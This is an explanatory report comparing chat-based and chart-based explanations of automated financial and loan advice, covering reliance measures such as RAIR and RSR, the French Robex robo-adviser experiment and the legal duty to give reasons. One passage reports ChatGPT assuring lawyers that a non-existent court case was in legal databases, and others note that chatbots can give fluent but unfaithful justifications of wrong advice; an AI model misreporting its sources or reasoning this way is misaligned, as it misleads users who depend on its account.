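# Conversational versus graphical explanations of AI advice: which helps non-experts rely on it appropriately

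## What is being compared, and for whom

Automated advice is a recommendation or prediction that a computer system produces about someone's case and that a person then accepts or rejects. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, and clinicians use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. For savings, the advice usually comes from a robo-adviser, an online service that uses an algorithm to recommend investments based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, describe this advice as low-cost and typically tailored to characteristics such as the client's attitude to risk. Many people cannot easily check the automated advice they receive, so designers add explanations, mainly as pictures or conversation.

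*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) studied a leading French robo-adviser that gives each client a risk score from 2 to 10. For a cautious saver with a score of 2, it recommends putting 70% of the money in "euro funds", which protect the capital and offer limited returns, and 15% each in bonds and shares. Some clients in the study also saw a bar chart of the factors behind their score: how long they meant to invest, how likely they were to withdraw money early, their attitude to risk and their financial capacity. A chat could give the same reasons in sentences. The saver might ask why so little goes into shares, read that a short investment horizon was the main reason, and then ask how the advice would change if they invested for another ten years.

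### Non-experts and appropriate reliance

A non-expert here is someone without training in the subject of the advice, whatever they know about machine learning, the technique by which programs learn patterns from past cases. A data scientist opening a first savings plan is therefore a non-expert, while a heart surgeon reading a cardiac prediction is an expert, even if the charts that explain it are unfamiliar. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 100 papers, records the two kinds of knowledge separately. Of the 121 user studies in those papers, 57 reported what participants knew about the subject; 35 of these recruited experts and only two recruited people with no knowledge of it. The other 64 may well include many lay people, since 22 experiments in the survey recruited participants through crowdsourcing platforms, but a reader often cannot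 tell whether a study's participants were non-experts in this sense.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows human factors research in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A saver can distrust a service and still click "accept". *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) defines appropriate reliance as following a recommendation when it is correct and overriding it when it is not. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. If a system is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who always accepts its advice over-relies in three, and a person who always refuses it under-relies in seven. An explanation that merely makes people accept advice more often will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

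Advice about savings is wrong when it does not fit the client, for example when a service tells someone who needs the money next year to put all of it in shares. A sound recommendation can still lose money, because nobody knows in advance how the markets will move.

### The kinds of explanation

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), participants saw eleven facts about a loan applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history, and a model's prediction of whether the applicant was creditworthy. (XAI means explainable AI, and a model is the program that makes the prediction.) Most participants (77.5%) had no background in machine learning. Participants could consult five kinds of explanation, each suited to a different question.

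Feature importance shows which facts mattered most. A widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the prediction for this applicant into positive or negative shares, one for each fact. To find the share due to income, it adds income to different combinations of the other facts and takes a weighted average of the changes in the prediction. Suppose the average chance of approval is 60%, and this applicant's credit history adds 20 points, a low income takes away 25 and the size of the loan takes away 15. If the remaining facts contribute nothing, the model's prediction is 40%.

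A feature-based explanation shows which facts about the person or case drove the recommendation, and how strongly. Such explanations can be less personal than they look. The French robo-adviser's bars show averages over all clients with the same score, so a saver who scored 2 because they fear losses sees the same chart as one who scored 2 because they plan to buy a house soon. Feature-based explanations can also leave out the direction of an effect. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a tool at the Swedish public employment service that lists ten factors behind each assessment, such as length of unemployment and city of residence, without explaining how they contributed. One caseworker complained of sometimes not understanding "what tilts the scale".

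A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with 200 euros more income a month. He and colleagues used a method that looks for the smallest such change. With a what-if tool, the applicant chooses the change, such as a smaller loan, and sees the new prediction. Refused applicants who want to know what to do next will probably find either more useful than a ranking of facts, particularly if they cannot change the top-ranked fact.

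A partial dependence plot is a curve that shows how the model's average prediction changes as one fact, such as income, goes from low to high while everyone's other facts stay the same. It suits people who want to know whether the model makes sense in general, but it can mislead those who read it as a forecast for their own case. A decision path comes from a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of tests, and lists the tests that led to a particular result. The path for a refused loan might show that the applicant had a credit history on file, their income was below one threshold, and the loan was above another.

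Saliency maps highlight the areas of an image that most influenced a prediction, such as the edge of a mole in a photograph of skin. Because they apply to images, they appear in health advice but rarely in loan advice. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, point out that a related method first divides the image into patches by colour and edge, and that these patches often don't match a meaningful part of the image, such as a dog's ear.

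Some of these explanations suit one medium better than the other. A counterfactual fits in a sentence, whereas a partial dependence plot is a curve. A designer who replaces charts with chat may therefore also change what the system explains.

### From fixed chart to free chat

The simplest format is the static chart, which looks the same to every user and cannot be changed. An adjustable chart updates when the user changes a value. Robex, an experimental robo-adviser that Bertrand presented in *Quel degré de contrôle* (2023), had static, adjustable and conversational versions. Static formats remain common. The survey of 100 papers found 42 explanation set-ups that users could not interact with and 44 that they could.

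"Interactive" is a loose term. Sokol and Flach distinguish an interactive interface from an explanation that the user can change. Zooming in on a curve changes only the display, but an applicant who cannot earn more can get a different and more useful explanation by asking for a counterfactual that keeps income fixed. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies, found the evidence for the benefits of interactive explanations unclear, and the loose terminology may be part of the reason.

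An explanation dashboard is a screen on which the user opens different charts and tools. In the loan experiment, it had a tab for each of the five methods and showed one at a time. The scripted chat in the same experiment offered the same methods through buttons and menus. The user picked a topic, then a question, and received a prepared type of answer. Users could not word questions freely, and several of the answers were charts with a short description.

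Free chat with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, removes that restriction. The version that He and colleagues built on GPT-4 interpreted whatever the user typed, ran a suitable explanation method and used the result to write an answer. Barbu and colleagues limited their language model to selecting the explanation method. The software displays the method's output through fixed templates and never passes it to the model, so the model cannot misreport a number.

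In both systems, the language model explains a separate model's prediction, whereas a general chatbot asked for the reasons behind its advice has to explain its own answer. Berman argues that reasons given afterwards may be plausible reconstructions that do not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer, and cites two American lawyers who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT said the case was in legal databases, but it did not exist. The two formats are also getting harder to separate, because people now ask chatbots to make charts. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observes that the user must then check the chart using the chart itself as evidence.

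### Four differences in one comparison

Replacing a bar chart with a chat window changes at least four things: words replace pictures, the user can ask questions, the system seems more human, and a person may be answering, or the user may think one is. These features occurred together in the survey of 100 papers, where the chatbots explained only in text and the dashboards relied mainly on visuals. The sample included only four chatbots, compared with 21 dashboards, but the pattern is what one would expect from how such products look.

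The four can vary separately. A printed paragraph uses words but doesn't let readers ask questions, while a what-if tool lets users get answers without dialogue. Human likeness can vary while the chat stays the same, as in an experiment on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where 178 people encountered a chatbot represented by a stylised photograph of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. *“In Design and Humans we Trust”?* treats human involvement as a factor separate from a robo-adviser's layout and questionnaire.

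Even if each of the four differences has only two settings, there are sixteen possible combinations, and an experiment that compares one chart with one chat tests only two of them. If the chat group does better, any of the four differences, or several together, could be the cause. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) faced this problem in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations*, where the conversational version of Robex raised trust. They suggest that people may have trusted it more because the format was familiar or because they tended to see it as human. They also describe both formats as mixtures of text and visuals, so the study only partly compared words with pictures.

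The cause of any benefit matters to anyone building the service. A dashboard with a question box might provide the same benefit if it comes from asking questions, but if it comes from a human-like manner, users may trust the service more without making better decisions. Barbu and colleagues used the same model and explanation methods in a chat and a dashboard, so any difference can be attributed to the interface as a whole, though not to one of its parts. With five participants, the study is only suggestive.

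### The case for conversation and the case for charts

The argument for conversation begins with how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, draws on argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's model of explanation as a dialogue with rules for starting, taking turns and stopping. One answer may prompt another "why", and the listener may move from asking for a reason to disputing it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Lin et al. (2026) note that an adviser can elaborate, answer objections, compare alternatives and restate its position over several turns. A fixed chart cannot do these things when a saver asks a question its designer did not foresee.

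Conversation may also be easier because users don't have to work out which view answers their question, as Barbu and colleagues note they must with a dashboard. An applicant who wonders "would a smaller loan have gone through?" has to know to open the what-if tab rather than the SHAP tab. In a chat, the applicant can just ask. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports that conversational interfaces generally take less effort to learn, but that their appeal can fade in repeated tasks as people get used to a graphical one. Someone who opens a savings plan once in ten years never gets that practice, so the case for conversation is stronger for non-experts than for professionals.

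Charts work better when a decision depends on seeing several values together. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the lasting overview of a dashboard with the step-by-step exchange of a chat. It draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when information is presented in a form that suits the task, and on Larkin and Simon's 1987 distinction between diagrams and sentences. A diagram shows related items together, while someone reading sentences has to take in the items one at a time and remember them. The French robo-adviser's panel shows alternative portfolios side by side. The share in euro funds is 70% at a score of 2, 60% at 3, 40% at 4 and 20% at 5, so a saver can easily see how quickly the protection falls as the score rises. In a chat, the saver might need four questions to make the same comparison, unless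 they think to ask for a table.

Charts can also show people things they would not have asked about. A saver who does not realise that the investment horizon affects the recommendation will not ask about it, but a bar labelled "horizon" is on the screen regardless. He et al. also observe that not all users can articulate what they need to know, but they count this as a reason to prefer conversation, since a chat can guide people through the possibilities. Whether it does so depends on its prompts, and a chart helps only if the saver can read it, which Bertrand found was not always easy.

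Both arguments are mainly about access to information, but to catch bad advice the saver also has to notice that the reasons do not match the facts. For instance, the recommendation might assume the money will stay invested for twenty years when the saver needs it for a deposit in two. A chart may show the mistaken figure clearly, and a chat lets the saver challenge it, but the chat can also respond with a fluent defence of the wrong recommendation. Barbu and colleagues mention persuasive fluency as a known worry about conversational explanation. Lin et al. cite some experiments in which dialogue improved appropriate reliance and others in which it led to over-reliance on wrong advice.

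## Measuring reliance, comprehension and decision quality

When experiments disagree about whether dialogue helps people rely on advice appropriately, the researchers may have measured different things. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions, 20 of them with novices, and concluded that the field still lacks agreed measures. Studies also differ in when participants see the advice, and this timing limits what researchers can calculate.

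### Two experimental designs

In the two-step design, participants decide, see the advice and decide again. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, each participant first judged an applicant without help, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this order. The first answer records the person's own judgment, so if someone answers "not creditworthy", sees the opposite prediction and changes their mind, the advice or its explanation is almost certainly the cause.

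In the single-choice design, participants see the advice from the start and decide once. Bertrand tested Robex this way. After answering questions about their goals, financial knowledge and appetite for risk, 256 people each received one recommendation for a life-insurance savings plan and said whether it seemed suited to their situation. Half unknowingly received a wrong recommendation. The study tested three explanation formats and a version with no explanation, each with right advice for one group and wrong advice for another, making eight groups of 32.

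A researcher cannot tell from one accepted plan whether that client relies on advice appropriately, because an uncritical client would have accepted it too. The evidence comes from comparing groups:

acceptance gap = share who accept right advice − share who accept wrong advice

If 24 of 32 people accept the right recommendation and 20 of 32 accept the wrong one, the gap is 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points. If a new explanation raises the numbers to 28 and 24, the gap stays the same. People accept more advice but are no better at rejecting bad advice. The Robex study compared acceptance of right and wrong advice in this way, and Bertrand and colleagues concluded that feature-based explanations did not improve appropriate reliance.

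Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out two problems with asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. People may stay close to their first answer because they have already given it (anchoring), and many real decisions include no independent first step. A robo-adviser's client, for example, does not draw up a portfolio before seeing the recommended one. The single-choice design is closer to that situation, but it does not record what the client would have chosen alone.

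Some studies have each participant judge many cases, answering each one only once. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge 16 used-car prices each, with AI advice on the screen that was right in 12 cases and wrong in four. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. This design measures how often each person follows right and wrong advice, but not what they would have thought without it.

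### The formulas and a worked example

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues took up the problem of measurement in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They object to simple follow rates because a person who follows right advice may have recognised that it was right, or may already have held the same opinion. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. RAIR and RSR therefore use only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Both measures need the two-step design because researchers cannot identify these cases without a first answer.

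To illustrate the measures, suppose an AI and two users, X and Y, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 70 right. Before seeing its advice, X and Y give identical answers, 60 of them right. They differ only in how they respond to the advice, and both keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Type of case | Cases | X correct at the end | Y correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
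| Both right at first | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 (switches in 15) | 9 (switches in 9) |
| Only the person right | 15 | 3 (holds firm in 3) | 9 (holds firm in 9) |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 63 |

The next table gives the formulas and both users' results. The agreement and switch fractions are measures that He and colleagues report alongside RAIR and RSR.

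| Measure | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 87/100 = 87% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 27/40 = 67.5% | 15/40 = 37.5% |
| RAIR | switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 15/25 = 60% | 9/25 = 36% |
| RSR | own answers kept when only the person was right ÷ cases where only the person was right | 3/15 = 20% | 9/15 = 60% |
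| Accuracy | correct final answers ÷ all cases | 63/100 = 63% | 63/100 = 63% |

X and Y end with the same accuracy but rely on the AI differently. X gains 15 correct answers by following the AI and loses 12, while Y gains 9 and loses 6. Reporting only RAIR would favour X, and reporting only RSR would favour Y. Studies need to report both measures, because a person who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse.

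Both users do slightly better than they would alone, but they would have got 70 by always following the AI. Neither X nor Y meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, which requires people to do better with the advice than either they or the AI would do alone.

RAIR and RSR also miss one possible benefit of explanations. Someone who learns from the first few may start getting later cases right before seeing any advice. Those cases then move into the "both right" row, which neither measure counts. Accuracy reflects the improvement but doesn't show its cause.

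### Following more and telling right from wrong

The same numbers give the follow rates that a single-choice study would record. X follows 60 of the 70 right recommendations (86%) and 27 of the 30 wrong ones (90%). Y follows 54 of the 70 right ones (77%) and 21 of the 30 wrong ones (70%). X follows more advice of both kinds, and follows wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Y follows right advice seven points more often than wrong advice, which suggests a modest ability to tell the two apart.

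Even that modest ability comes from opinions Y held before seeing the advice. Both users already agreed with the AI in 45 of the 70 cases where it was right and 15 of the 30 where it was wrong, so a person who ignored the AI completely would still agree with it 14 percentage points more often when it was right. In the 40 cases of disagreement, Y switches 36% of the time when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, while X switches 60% and 80% of the time. Both switch more often when the AI is wrong, so neither can tell when to switch.

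This overlap also affects the acceptance gap in a study like Robex, which makes the size of a single gap harder to interpret. But random assignment should give the groups similar opinions at the start, so if one explanation produces a wider gap than another, a researcher can still attribute the difference to the explanation.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy to expect from someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the person follows a share A of the recommendations and the AI is right with probability p, then:

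expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

X follows 87 recommendations. Someone who followed 87 at random would expect 0.87 × 70 + 0.13 × 30 = 64.8 correct answers, and X does slightly worse than that. Y follows 75 and does slightly better than the 60 correct answers expected from following that many at random. With this AI, every ten extra recommendations followed at random add four correct answers on average. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise accuracy without teaching people anything about when the advice is wrong. Mishra and colleagues found this pattern with car-price advice. When they added detail and explanations, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people followed both right and wrong advice more often.

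Studies also define reliance terms differently. Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that are correct, which is simply accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. Y, who follows 75 recommendations when 70 are right, over-relies by this definition but also rejects 16 correct recommendations. Readers therefore need separate results for right and wrong advice, whatever a study calls its main result.

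### Tested and felt understanding

Researchers can test comprehension or ask people how well they think they understand. The simplest test is a quiz. Bertrand asked Robex users what share of the recommended plan was in euro funds, how risky the plan was on a scale from 1 to 5, and what is special about a euro fund. Three more questions covered the reasons for the recommendation, such as which of the user's characteristics had influenced it most. The two sets measure different things, because a client can remember the share in euro funds without knowing why Robex chose that share. Prior knowledge can also inflate the score, since a client who already knew what a euro fund was could answer that question without reading anything.

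A harder test is to have people predict the model's behaviour. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a model that forecast bicycle rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. They recruited people with decision-making jobs, without selecting for knowledge of machine learning. Participants practised with charts and either a chat assistant or written answers to common questions, then made their own forecasts. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions, with five options each, about how the model responds to particular conditions. The average score was about 48%, against 20% for guessing.

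Kruschel and colleagues also asked participants to locate the model's errors, which is probably the comprehension test closest to rejecting bad advice. In eight further questions, participants chose from six options the range of values (of wind speed, for example) where they thought the model went badly wrong. They scored about 33%, against 17% for guessing, so they had learned something about the model's weaknesses but still missed most of them. The researchers had taken away the chat and the written answers before these tests, so the scores reflect what people remembered rather than what they could look up.

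The loan experiment included a less direct test of understanding. He and colleagues asked participants which three facts had most influenced their own decision, and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking of what influenced the model. Participants scored higher if they named the facts that mattered most to the model, particularly in the right order. But someone who understands that the model puts credit history first may still think income is more important, and would score badly for disagreeing. The measure therefore mixes understanding with agreement, and agreeing with the model's reasons doesn't protect participants when those reasons are bad.

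Measures of felt understanding ask people to rate how well they follow the system, and these ratings can move in the opposite direction to performance. The clearest evidence comes from *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. People who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but they were worse on average at judging the decisions. A designer who chose between explanations by asking customers how confident they felt could well pick the less effective one.

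Confidence without matching performance fits the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. To show the illusion directly, a study needs to measure how well people think they understand a system and then test the same people on how well they understand it. He et al. suggest that the illusion may explain the over-reliance they observed. This is plausible, but over-reliance can also come from haste or from a reasonable belief that the AI is usually right.

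### Trust scores and behaviour

Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, in that the answers are a poor guide to what people do with a particular recommendation. Bertrand's questionnaire asked people to rate statements such as "I think Robex acts in my best interest", and one about whether they would need a human adviser to help them choose. The answers matter to a company that wants customers to return. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed it. It would probably be an even weaker guide to whether they followed the advice at the right times, since a trusting person follows wrong advice too.

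Behaviour can also change without a change in reported trust, so a trust questionnaire alone can miss an effect. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Highlighting raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely changed. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

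Some comparisons of chats and dashboards measure only what people say they would do. Figliè and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each interface for later tasks. This measure was reasonable because only the chat used AI, so the dashboard gave no AI recommendation to accept or reject. But it captures preference and cannot show whether either interface helps people catch errors.

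### Small numbers and artificial conditions

Most experiments give each person few chances to show good judgement. In the loan experiment, each participant saw ten applicants, and the AI was wrong about three of them. RSR counts only the applicants that the AI got wrong and the participant had first judged correctly, so it depends on three cases at most. With one such case, a person scores either 0 or 1, and with none they have no score. The standard deviation of RSR, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.40 or more in four of the five groups. Averaging over about 60 people per group reduces this noise, but the study provides little information about any individual.

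The single-choice design needs even larger groups because each person contributes one answer. With 32 people in each group, the hypothetical acceptance gap of 12.5 points has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The margin grows to around 30 points when a researcher compares the gaps under two explanations. A researcher who finds no improvement with groups this size can rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

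To get enough wrong advice, researchers often make the AI less accurate in the study than it normally is. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review AI was right 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that it was right on only half. When p is 50%, the formula for random following gives 50% however much advice a person follows, so following more advice can't by itself raise the score. But few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong half the time, and participants who notice the errors may become more suspicious than they would be of a real service. Kruschel and colleagues trained their model on reduced data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals an hour to about 130 and produced odd patterns such as higher demand in strong wind. Those errors are easier to spot than a financial recommendation that overlooks when a client will need the money.

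The stakes are also low. A participant who judged every hotel review correctly earned an extra 1.92 euros, at 12 cents a review. Mishra and colleagues paid a flat fee, so careless answers did not reduce anyone's pay. People may check advice about their own savings more carefully, or they may be anxious and defer to it. Belton and colleagues paid for correct answers but also warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes, which a lender's website may not do. A trial with real clients would have real stakes, but no responsible firm would deliberately give some of them wrong advice, so such trials can usually measure little more than whether clients accept the advice.

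Accuracy becomes a poor measure of people's judgement when the AI is much better than they are. Participants in the loan experiment averaged 64.5% correct with an AI that was right 70% of the time, so they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Suppose the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a careful person corrects four of its five errors but also rejects six correct recommendations. That person gets 93 answers right, two fewer than someone who accepts everything. If all mistakes are equally serious, accepting everything is the better policy. But mistakes about savings vary in seriousness. One of the four corrected errors might have put next year's house deposit into shares, while the six rejected recommendations might have differed only slightly from what the client chose instead.

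Accuracy also depends on who decides what the right answer is. In the hotel-review study, the researchers knew which reviews were fake, and three independent experts judged the car prices. Belton and colleagues marked credit decisions as right or wrong using their own simplified model of who would fall behind on payments, and they acknowledge that lenders apply other criteria. In an experiment on savings advice, the designers must decide which plan suits which client. An obviously unsuitable plan makes a fair test, but if two plans are defensible, a participant who rejects the "right" one may still have made a good decision.

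## Explaining a savings recommendation to ordinary clients

Much of the direct evidence on explaining savings advice to non-experts comes from France and concerns *assurance-vie* (life insurance), which people use largely as a tax-efficient savings plan. Because the law treats it as insurance, anyone who sells it must tell the client why the plan suits them. A robo-adviser has no salesperson, so software has to produce the reasons. Bertrand and colleagues built Robex to find out whether these reasons help clients and whether the format matters.

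### The duty to give reasons

Article L.522-5 of the French insurance code requires the insurer or intermediary to state in writing, before a client signs, what the client needs and why the proposed contract is appropriate. The wording in French Business Law's *Article L522-5* also requires objective product information that is understandable, accurate and not misleading. That wording contains no preference for a chart over a dialogue, as long as the reasons are in writing.

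The duty remains in force and has grown since the Robex study. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a law of October 2023 extended it through the life of the contract, so a firm's explanations now have to serve returning clients as well as new ones. The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, published revised guidance on the duty in November 2024. The guidance applies from 31 December 2025, or from a date in 2026 for personalised recommendations (ACPR, 2024). Slides from ACPR (2026) list the guidance among the current rules for insurance distributors, alongside the insurance code and EU Directive 2016/97. A wider EU reform, the Retail Investment Strategy, could still change the European part of these rules. The Parliament and the Council adopted their positions on the reform in 2024, and negotiations were still under way in 2025 (AMF and ACPR, 2025).

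Under the ACPR (2024) guidance, compulsory advice means proposing a contract that fits the client's needs and giving the reasons. In a personalised recommendation, the firm also explains why one contract or investment option suits the client better than the others. This comparison takes more explaining, because "You have ten years to invest" is a reason for holding some shares but doesn't tell the client why a plan with half as many shares would be worse.

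According to ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023), the duty is meant to protect clients from investments that are too risky for them or that earn too little for their goals. Bertrand lists three aims behind it: helping clients understand the advice, helping them trust it to the right degree, and making distributors more accountable for what they sell. Explanations can achieve the last aim without the other two, because a supervisor can check written reasons even if no client reads them.

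In the ideal case that Bertrand describes, the client understands the recommendation, then the grounds for it, then checks whether those grounds are relevant and adjusts their trust accordingly. The check is probably the hardest step for a non-expert. Suppose the client is told that the plan puts 60% in shares because their attitude to risk is "moderate". They may understand this and still not know whether 60% is normal for a moderate investor. Bertrand also lists biases that can interfere, including automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for support for what one already believes).

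Bertrand's *Towards Informed Decision-making* includes a more modest aim for explanations, that clients should be able to spot glaring inconsistencies. This is a reasonable minimum for a savings product. To be protected, a client needs to notice when a plan is far too risky, but does not need to know the ideal share of bonds.

### What supervisors and novices wanted

Bertrand developed Robex from interviews with ACPR inspectors who oversee life insurance, then refined it through interviews with six consumer protection experts and five novice users. The two groups had different concerns, and the supervisors focused on risk. They considered existing tools too complex even for the intermediaries who sell the plans. They also thought feature-based explanations suited the legal duty well because they link the client's circumstances to the product.

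The novices had more basic concerns. They lacked financial knowledge, found it hard to take an interest in the task, and wanted explanations they could follow. Someone who does not know what a euro fund is learns little from being told that a short horizon increased its share. A sample of five people can show what kinds of difficulty exist, but not how common each one is.

Robex was meant to serve both groups. Its explanations linked the client's characteristics to the plan, as the supervisors wanted. They also defined important terms and described how the more complicated answers affected the result. They were fuller than a simple ranking of factors, but they gave people who already had little interest more to read.

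### The Robex experiment

Robex used rules rather than a model trained on data. Its questions covered the amount to invest, that amount's share of the client's financial wealth, and the client's goal, investment horizon, risk aversion, financial knowledge, experience and age. Each answer was weighted by coefficients and contributed to a risk score. The designers based the coefficients on discussions with ACPR inspectors and on documents the inspectors supplied. The program then proposed one of five fictional plans, ranging from cautious to risky.

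Bertrand recruited and paid 256 participants through the survey platform Lucid, most of them novices in finance. They answered questions about their financial knowledge but not about machine learning. After two attention checks and a summary of their profile, each participant saw a recommendation in one of four formats.

| Format | What participants saw | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The plan, with descriptions and definitions | Nothing |
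| Static graphic | The plan, plus a chart linking their characteristics to the proposed level of risk | Nothing |
| Adjustable graphic | The plan, plus a similar chart | Some of their needs, such as the amount or the goal, to see how the advice changed |
| Dialogic | The plan, plus the same information as the chart in sentences laid out like text messages | Nothing |

The right recommendations were plans that experts would consider roughly suitable for the person, and the wrong ones were deliberately too risky or too cautious. After accepting or rejecting the plan, participants could comment in their own words. They then answered the comprehension questions and rated their trust, interest and mental effort.

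The comprehension questions about Robex's reasons were based on each person's own answers. For example, someone who had no money in risky products had to say how this had affected the proposal. They also had to say how their investment goal had affected it.

Five of the six trust statements were about Robex's character or competence, such as whether it performed its role well, and the sixth was about needing a human adviser. None was directly about whether the plan itself was good. Someone who doubted the plan could therefore still give the service a high trust score because it seemed attentive.

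### More trust, but no better judgement

Bertrand and colleagues compared feature-based explanations, whether graphical or dialogic, with no explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve participants' understanding of the plan or their ability to accept suitable plans and reject unsuitable ones. The dialogic format did raise people's trust in Robex's recommendations, including the wrong ones, an increase that ACPR describes as misplaced.

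A higher trust rating for an unsuitable plan makes a bad decision more likely, though the rating is not itself a decision. It also runs against the purpose of the legal duty. A firm could comply by giving accurate reasons in friendly messages, yet those messages might make clients more comfortable with a plan that does not suit them.

The group without explanations still saw descriptions and definitions on its recommendation page, and these covered much of what the questions about the plan tested. The page already gave the share in euro funds, for example, and a chart of the client's characteristics could hardly help someone remember that figure. The result therefore doesn't show that explaining a product is useless, only that adding reasons to a decent product description did little for understanding.

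Participants who received wrong recommendations understood the facts about them less well than those who received right ones. Guessing may explain part of the difference. A cautious saver who has barely read the page will probably guess that the plan is cautious, because they asked for a cautious one. That guess will be correct unless Robex has wrongly proposed something risky. Some participants who appeared to understand the suitable plans may therefore have only assumed that the plans were suitable, which is the assumption that leaves clients exposed to bad advice.

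People with less education understood wrong recommendations less well but were more inclined to accept them. A study that reports only averages can miss that an explanation works tolerably for the typical client but fails those who most need protection.

The adjustable chart's disappointing result is more surprising, because participants could test the advice by changing the goal and seeing how the plan changed. But seeing a plan become riskier when the goal changes only shows that the system responds to the goal. To conclude that the original plan was wrong, participants would need some idea of how risky a plan for that goal should be, which the tool could not provide and novices by definition lacked.

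### Why the dialogue may have raised trust

Bertrand's two suggested reasons for the rise in trust, familiarity and human likeness, have different consequences for design. If familiarity was the cause, any familiar layout might have the same effect, including an ordinary letter. If people responded to a human-like presence, a designer could reduce the effect by keeping the sentences and removing the message bubbles. The experiment cannot show which reason is correct because it had no group that read the same sentences as a plain paragraph.

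Bertrand also observes that the graphical explanations were more concise but sometimes hard to read, which could explain why people trusted the dialogue more than the charts. It would not explain an advantage of the dialogue over no explanation, unless the hard-to-read charts put people off while the sentences reassured them.

The wording of the trust questions may be another reason. One statement was that Robex wanted to understand the client's needs, and sentences that discuss a client's goal, savings and attitude to risk make it seem that someone has listened. A bar chart with the same content looks more like a calculation. Participants may have been rating the manner of the explanation, and their ratings of competence may have risen along with their ratings of care. Separate results for each statement would help to test this.

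### How far the Robex result reaches

The study was much better able to detect a change in trust than a change in reliance. Trust was a rating based on several statements, and researchers can combine the right and wrong versions to compare 64 people per format. Reliance was measured by the acceptance gap, which has to be calculated from yes-or-no answers in four groups of 32.

If about 70% of people accept the plans they see, an explanation would have to widen the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice by about 45 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A gain of 15 points would be well worth having in practice, but this experiment would usually miss it. Bertrand's earlier plan for the project, in *Towards Informed Decision-making*, had 600 participants and three versions of Robex. With 100 people receiving right advice and 100 receiving wrong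 advice in each version, the detectable gain would still have been about 26 points.

Bertrand's slides report levels of statistical significance but not the size of the effects, so readers cannot tell whether the rise in trust was large enough to matter. The slides also flag results with p-values of up to 0.07. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the formats had the same effect, and researchers conventionally require 0.05 or less. Bertrand had eight groups, which form 28 possible pairs. Some pairs will differ by luck, so Bertrand used Tukey's test, which sets a stricter standard when a researcher makes many comparisons.

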